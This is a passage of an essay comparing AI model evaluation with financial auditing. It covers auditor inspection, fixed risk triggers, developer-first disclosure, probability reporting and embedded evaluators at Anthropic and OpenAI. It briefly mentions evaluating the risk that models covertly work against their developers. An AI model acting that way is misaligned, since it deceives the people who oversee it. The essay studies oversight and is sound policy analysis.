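The PCAOB inspects US audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) found that smaller firms with deficiencies in their inspection reports became more likely to warn about financially distressed clients afterwards.

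Lamoreaux (2016) found a related pattern among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments had refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern opinions than those it couldn't.

Both results suggest that inspection makes it riskier for auditors not to issue a going-concern opinion. They don't show whether auditors became more accurate or only lowered their threshold for issuing one, and a study of small audit firms may include too few bankruptcies to tell.

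Regulators can also reward caution by accident. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, reports an upward trend in going-concern warnings among companies that later went bankrupt, and wants the trend to continue (*Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits*, 2025). That is a reasonable goal, but looking only at bankrupt companies leaves out false alarms, so an auditor could satisfy the regulator by warning about nearly every company. The AFM also asks auditors to be more sceptical and gather better evidence, which could improve accuracy.

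Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and have it repeat the evaluation, much as the agencies in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. If they chose evaluations to repeat from both those with warnings and those without, they could find false alarms as well as misses.

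Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the body independent by having several governments appoint its board and many members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The body would still need people who can judge whether an evaluator elicited a model's full capabilities. Without them, it might only check paperwork. Such people are scarce, and the body would have to hire them away from the evaluators or developers it oversees.

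### Fixed triggers instead of judgment

A rule can require a warning, or at least a closer look, whenever a measurement passes a set point. This makes it easier for the evaluator to warn, because it can tell an angry client that it had no choice. It also makes staying silent harder to defend once the measurement has passed that point.

Belgian law makes a company's board justify treating the business as a going concern if it has accumulated losses on its balance sheet or has lost money two years in a row. Belgium's going-concern standard of 2000 required auditors to check both criteria. Auditors then missed fewer failing companies but raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had lowered their threshold for issuing a warning. According to *Rules rather than discretion in audit standards* (2009), by Carcello, Vanstraelen and Willenborg, misses fell most among smaller audit firms'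 clients that had both kinds of losses. Perhaps smaller firms had been less skilled or less able to resist pressure from their clients, and the rule helped with either problem.

Auditors still exercised judgment under the rule, since many companies that failed both criteria received no warning. In the 2010s Belgium replaced its standard with the international one. Among private companies under financial stress, false alarms then became less common and misses did not change, so auditors could evidently do better than they had under a domestic rule with clear-cut criteria.

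For AI, a trigger might be one success in ten attempts at a specified network attack. The rule has to specify the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of setting off the trigger in ten attempts but only a 27% chance in three. The rule would also have to specify the tools, memory and computing budget. Otherwise, developers could choose a set-up in which the model falls just short. Gujarat's auditors exploited a similar threshold by reporting readings just below the legal limit.

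AI triggers also go out of date quickly. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, the models will reach a trigger set at four times the current length in about nine months. The trigger would then go off for every leading model, so it wouldn't help anyone tell which was more dangerous. Someone would need the authority to update the triggers, and developers would lobby that person to set them high.

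A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to require an investigation but leave the conclusion to the evaluator. The evaluator could then explain why a high score was misleading, for example because the model had seen the answers in training. It would also have to explain any decision not to warn, which would make it harder to be lenient without anyone noticing.

### Making the developer report first

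The US accounting rule ASU 2014-15, which applies to accounting years ending after 15 December 2016, introduced a requirement that managers make their own going-concern assessment. If conditions raise substantial doubt, managers must disclose those conditions, even when their rescue plan removes the doubt. If the plan doesn't remove it, they must also state in the notes to the accounts that substantial doubt remains.

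An auditor who agrees with the managers no longer has to be the first to disclose the doubt. The client also has less reason to dismiss an auditor for repeating what it has already published. But if the managers deny any doubt, an auditor who disagrees has to contradict them publicly, and may be under more pressure to stay quiet than before.

Making the developer report first helps least when the developer denies a danger, which is when the public most needs an outside opinion. Under the earlier client-loss formula, the evaluator's threshold is 10% if the developer has already disclosed the danger and won't leave over a matching report, but 60% if the developer has denied it and will certainly leave.

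The arrangement may also change who is blamed after a failure. If managers have disclosed the trouble, an auditor that gave no warning can argue that investors already knew, but investors can ask why it stayed silent when even the managers had doubts. Owens and colleagues (2024) studied this question in experiments with mock jurors. Such experiments can help predict an auditor's legal risk, but they don't test whether disclosure makes real going-concern opinions more accurate.

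Some AI evaluators want to work in a similar order. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or disprove developers' claims about the risk that their models will covertly work against them. A developer that has to write down a specific claim can't easily reinterpret it after the tests. But the evaluator may spend all its time on the dangers the developer mentioned, so a good contract would reserve time for the evaluator to look for other dangers.

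### Reporting a probability instead of a yes or no

A plain warning reflects the evaluator's own threshold, which may not suit the reader. In the earlier worked example, where the two errors are equally bad, 13% of the models that get no warning are dangerous (114 of 876). Suppose a government agency considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants precautions above a 10% probability of danger. Since 13% exceeds that threshold, its best choice is to require precautions for all 1,000 models, whether or not they get a warning. This causes 800 units of harm if each needless precaution counts as one.

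If the evaluator published its probabilities, the agency could clear the 486 models below 10%. Twenty of those would be dangerous, but total harm would fall to about 510 units. Because the tests are the same in both cases, the improvement comes entirely from information that the yes-or-no report omitted.

Stated probabilities might also expose the evaluator to lawsuits. If it gave an 8% chance that a model could help attack a hospital and someone then used the model in such an attack, the victims' lawyers would point out that the evaluator had known about the risk. But it would also have disclosed that risk, and US auditors who warned before a failure tended to do better in court than those who didn't. A developer that sued over the estimate would struggle to prove it false. Publishing a probability is therefore probably safer for an evaluator than saying nothing, though no court has tested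 this. A confidential estimate offers much less protection because the victims never saw it.

A more practical worry is that developers could pressure the evaluator to lower its estimate. Suppose the evaluator believes the probability is 35% but reports 15%. Under the Brier score, this adds only 0.04, the square of the change, to the expected penalty. If a funder withheld $1 million for each full point of penalty, the evaluator would expect to lose $40,000, probably far less than it would lose if a large developer left. Outsiders would also find a lowered estimate harder to notice than a missing warning.

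Evaluators can also state in their reports how much they were able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. Because the levels don't measure danger, they would accompany a probability estimate rather than replace it. A 5% estimate based on a few days of prompts deserves less trust than one based on months of work with the model's training records.

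### Amodei's proposals for outside testing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that combines several of these arrangements. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies, or third parties they license, would then test for dangers including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

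A government agency that does the testing has no client to lose, but a licensed company does if the developer can choose it. If an unfavourable report could block a release, the company would face more pressure to report favourably, because such a report could harm the developer far more than it does now. The government could reduce that pressure by assigning testers itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

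Amodei also wants embedded evaluators inside every frontier developer, with roughly the same access as employees. This mainly improves the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to do this work, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about timing is sound because a developer may use a model internally for months before outsiders normally see it.

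In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave a METR team employee-like access and agreed that METR would publish its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing the danger of helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but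 they can't check METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticized the plan in September, when Amodei first compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the access at any time. METR itself also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR.

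The objection about revocable access seems the most serious, because it would apply to even the most independent evaluator. A law like the one Amodei proposes could remove this problem by requiring developers to give access. The law wouldn't solve the staffing problem, and it would make evaluators independent only if someone other than the developer chose them. METR's open account of the redactions is some evidence against the charge that METR would simply protect Anthropic, though one report can't settle that.

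Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and welcomes the work, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

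Legislation may not come soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

The table compares the arrangements by the cost or part of the test that each one changes.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Evidence | Main drawback for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
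| Conditional safe harbour | Lowers the cost of warning if it blocks developers' lawsuits, and the cost of a miss if it blocks victims' | Arguments from law and security research | Neither the developer nor the evaluator may be liable |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | Removes the threat of dismissal and penalises errors | False reports of compliance fell 80% in Duflo and colleagues' experiment | Too few qualified evaluators, and developers still control access |
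| Mandatory insurance | Makes the insurer pay for a miss | Weil's argument from insurers' incentives | No past claims to price from, and the largest losses exceed the cover |
| Inspection of evaluators | Raises the cost of poor work, especially misses | US auditors warned more often, but it is unclear whether they became more accurate | Inspectors need the same scarce experts |
| Fixed triggers | Makes a warning easier to justify and silence harder | Fewer misses and more false alarms in Belgium | Developers can aim just below the trigger, and it soon goes out of date |
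| Developer reports first | Lowers the cost of a warning that agrees with the developer | US rule on managers' disclosure; mock-juror experiments on blame | Helps least when the developer denies the danger |
| Published probabilities | Lets readers apply their own thresholds | Calculation from the bell-curve model | Developers can push for a lower number without anyone noticing |
| Embedded evaluators | Improves the test but raises the cost of losing access | METR's first assessment under Anthropic's new arrangement | The developer can redact evidence and, without a law, end the access |
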